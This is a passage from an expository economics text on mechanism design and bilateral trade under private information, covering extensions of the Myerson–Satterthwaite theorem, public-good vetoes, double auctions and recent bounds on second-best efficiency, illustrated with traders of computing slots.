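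This is a version of George Akerlof's 1970 market for lemons. The price must be 1 for every seller to sell, but B will pay only 0.75, the slot's average value to B. The minimum subsidy is therefore 0.25, which equals the average gain from trade. Unlike in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, one informed agent is enough to prevent trade, even though everyone knows that trade is worthwhile.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001), Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu studied agents whose private information has several dimensions, is independent across agents and affects other agents' values. They proved that, except in special cases, no incentive-compatible mechanism is efficient in this setting, even if participation is compulsory and outsiders supply money.

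Suppose S knows both its own value for the slot, s, and a quality, t, that matters only to B. B values the slot at b + t, so efficiency requires a sale whenever b + t exceeds s.

- Two sellers with the same s but different t have the same preferences over sales and payments. Either can imitate the other, so both must expect the same gain.
- As in the proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, the seller's expected gain falls with s at a rate equal to its probability of selling. Since sellers with the same s must expect the same gain whatever t is, their probability of selling cannot depend on t either.
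- Efficiency requires a seller with a higher t to sell more often, so no incentive-compatible scheme is efficient.

The theorem extends this conflict to information that also affects the agent's own value, but it requires that information to have more than one dimension. If each agent's information is a single number that affects its own value more than anyone else's, an efficient scheme in which agents report honestly can exist, although it may still fail to secure voluntary participation or balance the budget.

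The result also assumes that the payments are settled before anyone learns how the outcome turned out. Kosenok and Severinov describe Claudio Mezzetti's solution, in which agents first report their information and later report the payoffs they received. S's payment can then depend on what B says the slot was worth. B's own payment does not depend on this second report, so B gains nothing from either lying or being honest. Mezzetti's scheme also does not have to balance its budget.

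Correlation can also help here. In *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, McLean and Postlewaite (2003) modify a Vickrey auction, add payments to bidders, and give conditions under which the result is efficient. The payments can be very small if each agent is *informationally small*, which means roughly that the other agents' information already reveals most of what it knows. S does not meet this condition if nobody else has tested its hardware.

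### Agents who care how rich they are

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops the assumption of quasi-linear utility and considers *normal* goods, for which an agent will pay more as it gets richer. In their main example, an agent with money m has utility m without the good and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is private and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose S has the slot and $30, and B has $70. They hold a lottery in which the winner gets the slot and all $100, and S wins with probability 0.3. S's expected utility is 0.3 × 100 × (1 + θ), the same as without the lottery. B's expected utility rises from 70 to 70(1 + θ). The lottery doesn't depend on any reports, so nobody can gain by lying, and it needs no outside money.

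The lottery is also efficient, in that no other deal would make both agents better off. Money is worth more to whoever has the slot, so giving the slot to one agent and the money to the other is wasteful. But the original theorem uses a different kind of efficiency. Without quasi-linear utility, the agents have no common scale for comparing total value, and the lottery can give the slot to the agent with the lower θ.

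Garratt and Pycia's general theorem covers normal goods and risk-averse agents. For all but one division of money between S and B, efficient trade is possible if the agents' private information affects their utilities little enough. In two of the three cases of the proof in an earlier draft (Garratt and Pycia 2014), this is fairly unsurprising, because the private information is so limited that a fixed outcome, either no trade or trade on set terms, is efficient for every type. The third case requires a lottery whose odds depend on the agents' reports.

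In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia make the stronger claim that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information if their risk aversion is at a level supported by empirical evidence. None of the lotteries costs an agent more than it owns, whereas Crémer and McLean's bets can. However, Garratt and Pycia also find that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as preferences approach quasi-linearity. Their result therefore matters more for a house or a family firm than for a computing slot that costs a tiny part of either agent's wealth.

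Risk aversion can also reduce the loss in ordinary bargaining. Garratt and Pycia note that Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game approaches efficiency as agents become infinitely risk-averse, because they will not risk losing the deal to get a better price.

### Hours instead of a slot

S and B might be able to trade any number of hours instead of one indivisible slot. R. Preston McAfee studied this kind of trade in *Efficient Allocation with Continuous Quantities* (1991). According to Garratt and Pycia, he showed that efficient trade can be possible when the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party can absorb budget imbalances.

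An example shows how large the gains must be. Each hour costs S an amount s. B values the first hour at b and, after q hours, values another at b − q. The efficient quantity is b − s and the total gain is (b − s)²/2. Let s be uniform between 0 and 1 and b uniform between 1 + d and 2 + d. The smallest possible difference between b and s is then d, so every pair should trade something.

Krishna and Perry's test shows whether the agents can trade the right quantity without a subsidy. The VCG mechanism pays each agent the whole gain and can charge each agent what its most reluctant type expects to gain. Since the mechanism pays out the gain twice but trade produces it only once, the two charges, which total d² + d + 1/3, must cover the average gain of d²/2 + d + 7/12. This requires d to be at least √(1/2), or about 0.71.

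If d is 0.5, S and B cannot always trade the right number of hours, even though both know they should trade. If the slot were indivisible, with the same values of s and b, a fixed price of 1 would always be efficient. Divisible quantities make the efficient outcome harder to find because the agents must agree on how much to trade as well as whether to trade. They can still trade efficiently if the gains are certain to be large.

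### Two slots

When there are two goods, whether efficiency is possible can depend on how much more they are worth together than apart. Suppose S and B each own one slot, worth at most 1 by itself. Each also has a job that needs both slots and is worth at least 2. They can auction the pair between themselves, and the winner pays the value the loser reported for it. That payment is at least 2, which is enough to give each agent 1 for its original slot. Both agents are therefore willing to take part, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the agent that values the pair more gets it. If the payments only have to balance on average, any money left over can be shared in fixed amounts. Krishna and Perry's construction balances the payments exactly, and honesty is then a Bayesian equilibrium.

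In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) analyse this problem when each agent has a private value for each of two assets and another for the pair. The assets are *complements* if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if it is worth less.

| | One agent owns both | Each owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
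| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

If one agent owns two complements, the efficient outcome never splits them, and the problem is the same as for a single slot. If each agent owns one of two substitutes, each may have to be paid the highest possible value of its own asset, while the other asset adds relatively little to what it already has. This differs from shared ownership, where equal halves of one good made efficient trade possible. Equal halves are interchangeable, so a single private number determines what an agent wants. In Figueroa and Skreta's version with two identical assets, dispersed ownership can allow efficient trade even when the assets are substitutes.

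The positive result for an owner of two substitutes depends on the unusual assumption that the pair may be worth less to the owner than one asset alone, for instance because patents have maintenance fees. The owner may then be glad to give one away. Figueroa and Skreta say the result would disappear if the owner could discard an unwanted asset at no cost.

### Linking many deals

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein consider agents who face many similar decisions at once. Each agent must report each possible value as often as it is expected to occur. An agent who expects a high value in a tenth of cases can claim one in only a tenth of them, so exaggerating in one case leaves one fewer claim for the cases where the value really is high.

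A simple version for the slot uses ranks. S owns K slots, and both agents' values for each slot are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

1. Each agent ranks the slots from 1, the least valuable, to K, using every rank once.
2. A slot changes hands if B ranks it higher than S does. The price is the sum of the two ranks divided by 2(K + 1), which is the midpoint of the average values at those ranks.
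3. If B is honest, its ranks look random to S. Since S must use every rank once, its expected total payment is the same however it orders the slots. S can affect only which slots it is most likely to sell, and it prefers to sell the ones it values least. Honest ranking is therefore optimal, and the same reasoning applies to B.

The payments balance exactly, and the average gain per slot with K slots is (1/6)(1 − 1/K). If nobody refuses to take part, S and B get 90% of the first-best gain with ten slots and 99% with a hundred.

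Some agents would refuse to join because they would lose by it, such as a seller who values all ten slots at 0.9. But high and low values tend to average out, so such sellers are rare. By a normal approximation, fewer than 5% of sellers would refuse with ten slots and fewer than 1% with twenty. Allowing for refusals on both sides, the agents get about 87% of the first best with ten slots and 94% with twenty. Selling each slot separately under the second-best rule gives them 84%, so linking starts to do better at around ten deals.

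As Figueroa and Skreta point out, this approach relies on the law of large numbers, so it needs many independent decisions. If a heavy workload made S value all the slots highly that week, the approach would not help much. Whoever sets the quota must also know how often each value should occur, or the quota will force honest agents to lie.

### Repeated trade with changing values

Suppose instead that S and B make a series of deals, with new, independent values for each, and use the expected-externality payments, under which each gains 1/12 per deal on average. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of a gain of 1 at the next deal. The most reluctant types expect to lose 1/12 on the current deal. If refusing ends the relationship, they stay as long as their expected future gains, δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12, are at least as large as this loss, which requires δ to be at least 1/2.

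Agents who can leave after they learn the price must be more patient. In the worst case, S has to give up a slot worth almost 1 for 0.25. Under these payments, future gains outweigh that loss only if δ is at least 0.9.

In *Efficiency in Repeated Trade with Hidden Valuations* (2007), Susan Athey and David Miller study schemes in which honesty is optimal at each deal whatever the other agent reports. They also find that full efficiency requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/2 if the budget only has to balance on average. If the budget must balance exactly at every deal, full efficiency is impossible. The agents can come close by keeping a joint account that uses earlier surpluses to cover deficits, and the remaining loss disappears as δ approaches 1.

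Values usually persist from one deal to the next. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal extend the expected-externality idea to this case in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013). Each agent receives the change its latest report makes to the others' expected present and future gains. The scheme is efficient and balanced if the agents' information is private and evolves independently. It can also work without outside enforcement if the agents are patient enough, there are finitely many types, and current values eventually stop predicting later values.

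Persistence makes it harder to persuade agents to join. Suppose S and B already know their current values when they sign a lasting contract. At each later deal, an agent's value stays the same with probability λ, and otherwise it draws a new uniform value. A seller with value 1 then expects to have little to gain from trade for some time. The total gains cover the rents only if

δ ≥ 1/(2 − λ).

If values change completely each time, δ must again be at least 1/2. With λ = 0.9, it must be at least 0.91. If values never change, no level of patience below δ = 1 is enough, because the repeated deal is a larger version of the single deal.

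In *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (2015), Andrzej Skrzypacz and Juuso Toikka derive a general condition for efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade. They find that trading more often does not always make such trade possible, even when greater patience would. If S and B trade twice as often, δ rises in the formula for the slot because each waits half as long for the next deal, but λ rises too because their values have less time to change. If δ and λ both start at 0.9, efficient trade is impossible and remains so however often they trade, because their values change no faster than they discount the future.

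## More agents: public goods get harder, markets get easier

With more agents, private information can reduce efficiency far more than it did between S and B alone, or hardly at all. The outcome depends mainly on whether a deal needs every agent's consent or whether an agent that asks for too much is replaced by another.

### A project that everyone must approve

Suppose n agents are considering building a shared data store. Each agent's value for the store is private, independent of the others' values and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The store costs 0.25 per agent, so a larger group needs a more expensive one. Once it is built, every agent can use it. If any agent vetoes the project, the store isn't built and nobody pays.

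The store is worth building if the average value is at least 0.25, which is very likely in a large group because the average is close to 1/2. But the store is difficult to pay for. In a group of ten, an agent with value 0.9 could claim that its value is 0. This would change the decision only if the other nine values added up to at least 1.6 but less than the cost of 2.5, which happens less than 1% of the time. Honesty therefore gains the agent less than 0.01 on average. The scheme can't charge it more than that, although an equal share of the cost would be 0.25.

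By Krishna and Perry's test, no efficient scheme that agents can refuse raises more on average than the VCG mechanism. Here, VCG charges each agent any amount by which the others' combined values fall short of the cost. These payments cover 38% of the expected cost with two agents, 19% with three and about 0.5% with ten.

The group can raise more by building less often, because each report then matters more. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, writes out the constraint for projects of this kind. The constraint lowers each value to allow for rents, as Myerson and Satterthwaite do for B with α = 1, so v becomes 2v − 1. These adjusted values must cover the cost on average over the cases in which the group builds. If v̄ is the average value in those cases, then

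2v̄ − 1 ≥ 0.25, so v̄ ≥ 0.625.

The best voluntary scheme builds only if the average value is above a cut-off. In a large group, the average almost never gets that high. The table shows how often the scheme builds; the figures for 10 and 100 agents use a normal approximation.

| Agents | Store is worth building | Best voluntary scheme builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
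| 100 | almost always | about 0.002% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that, under very mild conditions, the probability that agents approve an efficient proposal goes to zero as their number grows. The result assumes that everyone must agree and that private values are independent.

The most important condition is that the lowest possible values, averaged over the group, must be below the cost per agent. If every agent valued the store at 0.3 or more, each would accept a charge of 0.25, and nobody would have to reveal their value. Norman shows that choosing the size of the project does not help either, because under a similar condition the expected size shrinks to zero.

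### Compensating everyone

A project can also fail because it harms people who must agree to it. In *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, Rob (1989) studied a firm that wants to run a polluting plant. Neeman (1999) explains in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* that the firm must compensate every resident, so each has a reason to exaggerate the harm. With many residents, the firm cannot meet their claims and still make a profit.

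Let each resident's harm be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the plant earn 0.75 per resident. An agent that values the data store at v then corresponds to a resident whose harm is 1 − v, so the table applies unchanged. The average harm is 1/2, so a large town should almost always allow the plant. But a resident can claim a harm of 1 with little risk of stopping it. With 100 residents, the best voluntary scheme almost never lets the plant run.

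The same calculation applies to a developer who needs 100 adjoining plots from 100 owners. Suppose each owner's value for their plot is uniform between 0 and 1, and the assembled site is worth 75. Together the plots are worth about 50 to their owners, but each owner can hold out for a price near 1. In *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (2012), Scott Duke Kominers and Glen Weyl argue that no mechanism that fully respects the owners' property rights can solve this holdout problem, and they ask when competition can replace compulsion.

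Competition helps here if the developer can use any 100 of a larger number of plots. It can buy the 100 cheapest and pay each owner the lowest ask among the plots it doesn't buy. Owners can't raise the price they receive by asking for more, so asking for their true value is a dominant strategy. With 200 plots available, the price averages about 0.50 and the site costs about 50. With 101 plots, the price averages 0.99 and the developer gives up. The developer needs about 134 plots to choose from for the average price to fall below 0.75.

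### Ways around the veto

A large group can still fund a public good voluntarily if the cost does not grow with the group. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) shows that, in this case, the best voluntary scheme approaches the efficient amount of the good as the group grows, provided that amount stays bounded. For example, if the data store costs 2.5 however many agents use it, the best voluntary scheme builds it about 21% of the time with ten agents, 74% with 100 and 93% with 1,000. A single report matters less in a larger group, but the contribution required from each agent falls even faster.

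When the cost does grow with the group, being able to exclude agents can help. Norman shows that a fixed fee is nearly the best scheme for a large group. The group builds the store if the fees cover the cost, and only agents who pay can use it. If the store costs 0.20 per agent, a fee of about 0.28 is enough, because about 72% of agents are willing to pay it. The gain averages 0.26 per agent, compared with 0.30 if everyone could use the store, because the other 28% stay out even though letting them in would cost nothing. At the original cost of 0.25, even the fee that raises the most money, 0.5, only just breaks even on average, and Norman's limit results don't settle that case.

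A group can also take away the veto. Suppose it always builds the store and charges everyone 0.25. With ten agents, it gets almost the whole possible gain, but about a quarter of agents value the store at less than they pay. In *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) show that when agents have two possible values, a vote can always make the efficient decision if the required number of "yes" votes is chosen correctly. The vote works because the losers must accept the result. In many cases, an even-chance lottery can then decide who pays.

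Neeman proposes a milder change, dividing the rights between the polluting firm and the residents. The firm may produce up to some level without permission, and residents may block anything above it. A resident then has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the harm, like a half-owner of the slot. A suitable division allows efficient voluntary bargaining in some towns. Neeman finds that the others need some compulsion, but only a little if the rights are well divided.

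### Does correlation rescue large groups?

Residents' harms may also depend on something they share, such as how toxic the smoke is. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that large towns can then reach the efficient decision, even if no resident ever has to pay. In the paper's simplest case, each resident's harm is either 0 or 1. The scheme compensates harmed residents only when every resident reports harm. An unharmed resident thinks this is very unlikely, so they expect to gain almost nothing by lying.

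But the payments are extreme. Suppose the share of residents who suffer harm is uniform between 0 and 1, and the plant earns 0.75 per resident. With 100 residents, Pesendorfer's formula implies that each one receives about 28 times its harm when all report harm. The plant should not run in that case, so it earns nothing towards the total bill of over 2,800. In nearly every case where the plant does run, harmed residents receive nothing. The budget balances only on average, so someone outside the town must bear the risk. If the budget must balance every time, Pesendorfer finds only that the plant sometimes runs in a large town.

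Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, argue that another kind of correlation is more common. An agent may know a lot about its neighbours, but its own value reveals almost nothing more about the group's average, which surveys and the press have already made public. In their model, voluntary bargaining still fails in large groups if the rules treat all agents alike. In one example, each agent either gains 1 or loses 1 from a reform, and values are correlated only between neighbours. As the number of agents, n, grows, the reform becomes almost certain to be worthwhile, but its chance of passing falls at least as fast as 1/√n if there is a limit on what anyone can be made to pay.

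Correlation therefore helps a large group only if an agent's own value reveals something about the whole group that isn't already public. That could be true of a new pollutant nobody has studied, but it is much less likely for a familiar one, where residents differ mainly in how much they mind it.

### A market with many buyers and sellers

Now suppose m agents each own one of m identical computing slots, and m other agents each want one. All 2m values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The slots should go to the m agents with the highest values.

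Under the VCG mechanism, each buyer who gets a slot pays the highest value among the agents left without one. Each seller receives the lowest value among the agents who end up with a slot. With one buyer and one seller, these amounts are s and b, as in the broker's scheme. As the market grows, they move closer together, and their average difference is 1/(2m + 1). On average, m/2 slots change hands, so

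average deficit = m/(2(2m + 1)),

average gain from trade = m²/(2(2m + 1)).

The deficit is thus 1/m of the gain. As with S and B, the deficit is also the minimum subsidy for efficient trade. The next table compares this subsidy with the minimum subsidy for building the data store whenever it is worth its cost of 0.25 per agent. Both are given as shares of the gain from the efficient outcome.

| Agents | Data store | Market for slots |
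|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2% |

In the market, a seller who pretends to have a higher value risks losing its sale to a rival, so it needs less rent to stay honest. In a large group, an agent with a veto over the store can misstate its value with almost no risk of losing the deal, so the scheme must allow every agent enough rent to keep it honest.

### Giving up one trade

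A market can also do without the subsidy if it sometimes gives up a trade. McAfee described how in *A Dominant Strategy Double Auction* (1992). Suppose four buyers and four sellers report these values:

| Rank | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

1. The scheme ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest value up. The first three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5.
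2. It averages the reports of the first pair that shouldn't trade. Here the average is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. If this price suited the third pair, all three pairs would trade at it.
3. The third buyer won't pay 0.65, so the scheme drops the third pair and uses its reports as prices. The first two buyers pay 0.6 each, and the first two sellers receive 0.5 each.

The scheme gives up the least valuable of the three trades, worth 0.1, and has 0.2 left over. Under VCG payments, the three buyers would each pay 0.5 and the three sellers would each receive 0.6, for a deficit of 0.3. McAfee's scheme in effect swaps these two prices and excludes the pair whose reports set them. Each buyer then pays at least as much as each seller receives, so the scheme never runs a deficit.

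Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy because the other agents' reports determine both the price an agent faces and the report at which it stops trading. The first buyer pays 0.6 whether it reports 0.9 or 0.7, and it loses the slot if it reports less than 0.6. The excluded buyer could trade by reporting 0.65, but it would then pay 0.65 for a slot it values at 0.6. The excluded seller would have to ask less than 0.2, and it would receive only 0.2 for a slot it values at 0.5.

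If the fourth seller's value were 0.7, the price in step 2 would be 0.55. The third pair would accept it, and all three pairs would trade with no money left over.

In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes the loss from McAfee's scheme as at most one trade, between a buyer and a seller who are nearly indifferent to trading. That description fits large markets but not small ones. With uniformly distributed values, always dropping the last pair loses 31% of the gains from trade with four agents on each side, 5.6% with ten and 0.06% with 100. McAfee's scheme loses less because it sometimes keeps the last pair. S and B have no second pair to set a price, so the scheme would never let them trade, and they would do better with a fixed price.

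Traders can lose more from the money left over than from the missing trade. If the scheme always drops the last pair and a broker keeps the leftover money, the broker takes about 3% of the gain from trade in a market with 100 buyers and 100 sellers.

### How quickly ordinary markets improve

Most markets don't use McAfee's rule. In an ordinary double auction, agents submit sealed offers and a single price clears the market, so they still have a reason to shade their offers. Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency as the Number of Traders Increases* (1989) that, under the best possible voluntary scheme, the share of the gain that is lost falls almost as fast as 1/m², or faster.

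Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Steven Williams found a similar rate for the ordinary double auction in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994). In the equilibria they study, with m traders on each side, agents' offers differ from their true values by at most an amount proportional to 1/m, and the share of the gain lost is at most proportional to 1/m². Doubling m therefore cuts the limit on this share to a quarter.

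An agent's offer affects the price only if it is near the margin between trading and not trading, which is less likely in a larger market. Agents therefore shade their offers less, and the only trades that fail are between agents whose values differ by roughly 1/m. The number of such pairs stays small as the market grows, so the total loss is also roughly proportional to 1/m. Since the total gain grows in proportion to m, the share lost is roughly proportional to 1/m².

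These results assume independent private values and interchangeable goods. Adding traders would not have the same effect if each slot suited only one buyer's software.

### A fishery, a pollution agreement and computing time

A shared fishery has both a public-good problem and a market problem. Limiting the total catch is like building the data store, because every boat owner benefits from larger fish stocks and can understate that benefit. The incentive to refuse may be even stronger in a fishery, because an owner who refuses can keep fishing while the others hold back, whereas a veto on the data store leaves everyone without it. But if an authority sets the total catch and gives each owner a tradable share, an owner who wants to catch more can buy shares in a market from whoever offers the lowest price.

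Oil fields are a similar case, because several owners often pump from the same reservoir. They could recover more by running the field as a single unit, called unitization, but this usually requires many of them to agree. Lehrer and Neeman cite a finding by Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins that as late as 1975, as many as 60% of oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully unitized, although people generally agreed that unitization was efficient. Private information is probably only part of the reason, but we would expect such delay if each owner could hold out for a larger share.

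A pollution agreement is close to the pure veto case if every resident must accept it. Agreement is easier to reach if a law sets total emissions and many firms can make the cuts. One firm's cut can then replace another's, so no firm can demand much more than the cost of its own cut. But setting the total is the hardest part, and the law does that without everyone's consent.

Computing time is mostly a market problem, as long as many owners offer slots that can run the same jobs. S's private information matters much less if B can easily buy from someone else. But if a job needs every machine in a cluster with 100 separate owners, each owner can veto it, like the owners of the 100 plots. If another cluster can run the job, the two groups of owners compete, although the members of each group must still agree on how to divide the payment.

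## How much of the gain is lost

When S's and B's values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best voluntary scheme loses about 16% of the first-best gain. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not give the loss for other distributions, and until 2022 nobody had ruled out a loss close to 100%. A series of papers since then shows how large the loss can be, both for the best possible scheme and for simpler ones.

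### Gains and total welfare

We can measure the loss in two ways. We can divide the second-best gain from trade by the first-best gain, which gives (9/64)/(1/6), or 84%, in the uniform case. We can also compare *total welfare*, the value of the slot to whichever agent ends up with it. S's value averages 1/2, so total welfare is 1/2 + 9/64 in the second best and 1/2 + 1/6 in the first best, a ratio of 96%.

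The second ratio is higher because it includes value S had from the start. If S and B never traded, they would get none of the gain but 75% of the total welfare. If every value were higher by 1, the same scheme would still get 84% of the gain, but its share of total welfare would rise to 98%. The first ratio is therefore the better measure of what bargaining achieves.

McAfee cites a result by Ausubel and Deneckere that, when bargaining takes time, the agents can eventually make every worthwhile deal. The gain is then lost through delay rather than through missed deals.

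### An example that loses a quarter

In 2016, Blumrosen and Mizrahi proved that for some distributions no voluntary scheme without outside money gets more than 2/e (about 74%) of the first-best gain. We can get the same figure from an example. Suppose B's value exceeds t with probability e^(−Lt), and S's value is below t with probability e^(−L(1−t)), for t between 0 and 1 and some large number L. B's value is then usually close to 0 and S's close to 1, so trade is rarely worthwhile.

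1. When b does exceed s, the gap between them is about 1/L on average.
2. In the uniform case, a deal with gap g added 1 − g to the rents. Here nearly every deal adds 2/L, whatever its gap. Half of this goes to sellers with lower values and half to buyers with higher values.
3. The completed deals must therefore have an average gap of at least 2/L. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, so those above 1/L average exactly 2/L, and the best scheme allows only these.
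4. A share 1/e of the worthwhile deals passes this test. Their average gap is twice the average for all worthwhile deals, so the scheme gets 2/e of the gain.

### Letting one agent make the offer

A limit on the loss has to be proved for every distribution, whereas a single example can show that the loss is sometimes large. The second-best scheme is hard to calculate in general, so researchers first looked for a simpler scheme that never does too badly. They settled on the *random-offerer mechanism*, in which a coin toss decides whether S or B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform case, S asks for (1 + s)/2 if chosen. The average gain is 1/8 whether S or B makes the offer, so the mechanism achieves 75% of the first-best gain.

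The coin toss limits the loss when one agent makes very inefficient offers. Suppose S's value is just above 0, and B's value is at least p with probability 0.01/p, for any p from 0.01 to 1. S's expected profit from asking p is (p − s) × 0.01/p, which increases with p. S therefore asks 1 and sells only 1% of the time, which yields about 18% of the possible gain. But if B makes the offer, S accepts almost any price, and they get nearly the whole gain. The coin toss therefore yields about 59% on average.

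Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that the random-offerer mechanism always achieves at least 1/8.23 of the first-best gain, or about 12%. Fei raised this bound to 1/3.15, or about 32%, the same year. Because the mechanism is voluntary and needs no outside money, the second-best scheme achieves at least as much. The worst case for the second best therefore had to lie between 32% and 74% of the first-best gain.

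The worst case for the random-offerer mechanism is still unknown. The mechanism can get less than half of the first best, contrary to a natural guess. Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, constructed distributions for which it gets less than 46.03%, and proved that it always gets at least 1/π, or about 31.8%. According to *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), Bei, Wu and Zhou have since raised the guarantee to 1/e, or about 36.8%.

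### Exactly one half

A preprint from June 2026 settled the question for the second-best scheme. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it always gets at least half of the first-best gain when values are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Their proof of the guarantee turns the problem into a procedure that builds a trading rule step by step:

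1. Count each unit of money left over as a gain of w, and each unit of shortfall as a loss of w. For every w, some trading rule gives the highest total of gains and weighted money. The second-best gain is the lowest of these totals. In the uniform case, the total is 1/6 at w = 0 and 4/27 at w = 1, and it reaches its minimum of 9/64 at w = 1/2. It is therefore enough to show that the total is at least half of the first-best gain for every w.
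2. Round the values to a grid, which does not change the worst case, and fix a distribution for S. A minimax theorem then reduces the problem to finding one trading rule that works for every distribution of B's value. A rule does so if it satisfies one inequality for each possible b.
3. Go through B's possible values from the lowest up. For each, copy the trading probabilities from the value before. If the inequality fails, raise them just enough to satisfy it, beginning with the sellers who value the slot least. Liu and colleagues show that if this procedure gets stuck, no rule would have worked.
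4. Suppose the procedure gets stuck for some distribution of S's value. Liu and colleagues show that it would then also get stuck for a distribution with one fewer step. There would be no shortest failing example, which is impossible, so the procedure never gets stuck.

The proof that no higher guarantee is possible uses distributions that resemble the exponential example but have longer tails. S's value is nearly always close to 1 and B's close to 0. S has a small chance of valuing the slot at exactly 0, and B has the same chance of valuing it at exactly 1. In between, the probability that B's value exceeds t is roughly proportional to 1/tᵃ, where a is a little below 1, and S's distribution is the mirror image of B's.

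Suppose a is 0.9 and the extreme values are very rare. Let one unit be the average gain from deals between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1. No seller has a lower value and no buyer has a higher one, so these deals add nothing to the rents and bring in one unit of money. Deals in which only one agent has its extreme value are worth another 18 units but would need two units of money, so the scheme can fund half of them, for a gain of 9 units. The remaining deals are worth only about 0.7 units and need far more money for each unit of gain. The best scheme therefore gets 10 units out of 19.7, or about 51%, and this share approaches one half as a approaches 1.

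The worst case is sensitive to the value of a. Liu and colleagues point out that if a is exactly 1, the best scheme gets nearly the whole gain as the extreme values become rarer. Trade is also almost never worthwhile in these examples, so the loss is a large share of a tiny gain. McAfee had already suggested that the share lost to private information tends to be largest when the possible gain is small. Half is therefore a minimum, and most pairs of agents with a substantial gain available should expect to get more.

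*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to larger groups, in markets where only certain buyers and sellers can trade with each other. These markets include a single buyer and seller as a special case, so the guarantee cannot be higher than one half.

The worst-case loss is much smaller for total welfare and occurs with different distributions. In the example above, S's value is nearly always close to 1, so welfare is high even without trade. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, found two lower bounds that cannot be improved. The second-best scheme always achieves at least 88.8% of first-best welfare, and at least 91.1% if B's distribution has a *monotone hazard rate*, which rules out long tails like the one above.

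### Posted prices

The second-best scheme makes honesty optimal only on average. Hagerty and Rogerson proved in 1987 that essentially the only schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy, satisfy individual rationality and have payments that sum to zero are fixed prices, also called *posted prices*, and lotteries over them.

In schemes without lotteries, as in the Groves schemes, S's report cannot affect what S receives in a sale, and B's report cannot affect what B pays. If B pays exactly what S receives, neither report can affect the price, so the price must be the same in every deal.

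In the uniform case, both agents accept a price p with probability p(1 − p), and when they do, the average gap between their values is 1/2. The average gain is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. The second-best scheme yields 9/64, so the best posted price yields about 11% less.

That loss may be acceptable for a scheme that still works when nobody knows the distributions well. If the posted price were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the gain would fall only from 0.125 to 0.120, and honesty would still be a dominant strategy. The second-best scheme requires the designer to know both distributions and the agents to share the designer's beliefs about them. Suppose a mediator runs the second-best rule for uniform values, but S knows that B's value is below t with probability t², so high values are more common than the mediator assumes. If S's value is 0.3, S then does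 best to report about 0.35. McAfee adds that the best response to a posted price is familiar and obvious, which leaves little room for mistakes.

McAfee also shows that the share of the first-best gain a posted price yields is at least the smaller of the probability that S accepts the price and the probability that B does. If B's median value is above S's, any price between the two medians therefore yields at least half of the first-best gain. The actual share is often higher. For example, when both values follow the same exponential distribution, the best posted price yields about 74% of the first-best gain and 86% of the second-best gain.

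Without a condition on the medians, a posted price is not guaranteed any fixed share of the first-best gain. In the example with probabilities e^(−Lt) and e^(−L(1−t)), worthwhile deals are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, but the gap in each is very small, so any single price misses most of them. No posted price gets more than 2/L of the first-best gain, which is 10% if L is 20, while the second-best scheme gets roughly three quarters. Here too the first-best gain is tiny, only about two billionths when L is 20.

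The table shows the share of the first-best gain that each scheme achieves.

| Scheme | Uniform values | Worst case for independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best scheme | 84% | 50% |
| Random offerer | 75% | between 37% and 46% |
| Best posted price | 75% | no positive guarantee |

Posted prices do much better on total welfare. Liu, Qin and Wang report that the best posted price always achieves at least about 73.8% of first-best welfare. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) raises the guarantee to 74.6% by letting B make an offer at or above a minimum price, but honesty is then a dominant strategy only for S.

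### Destroying money

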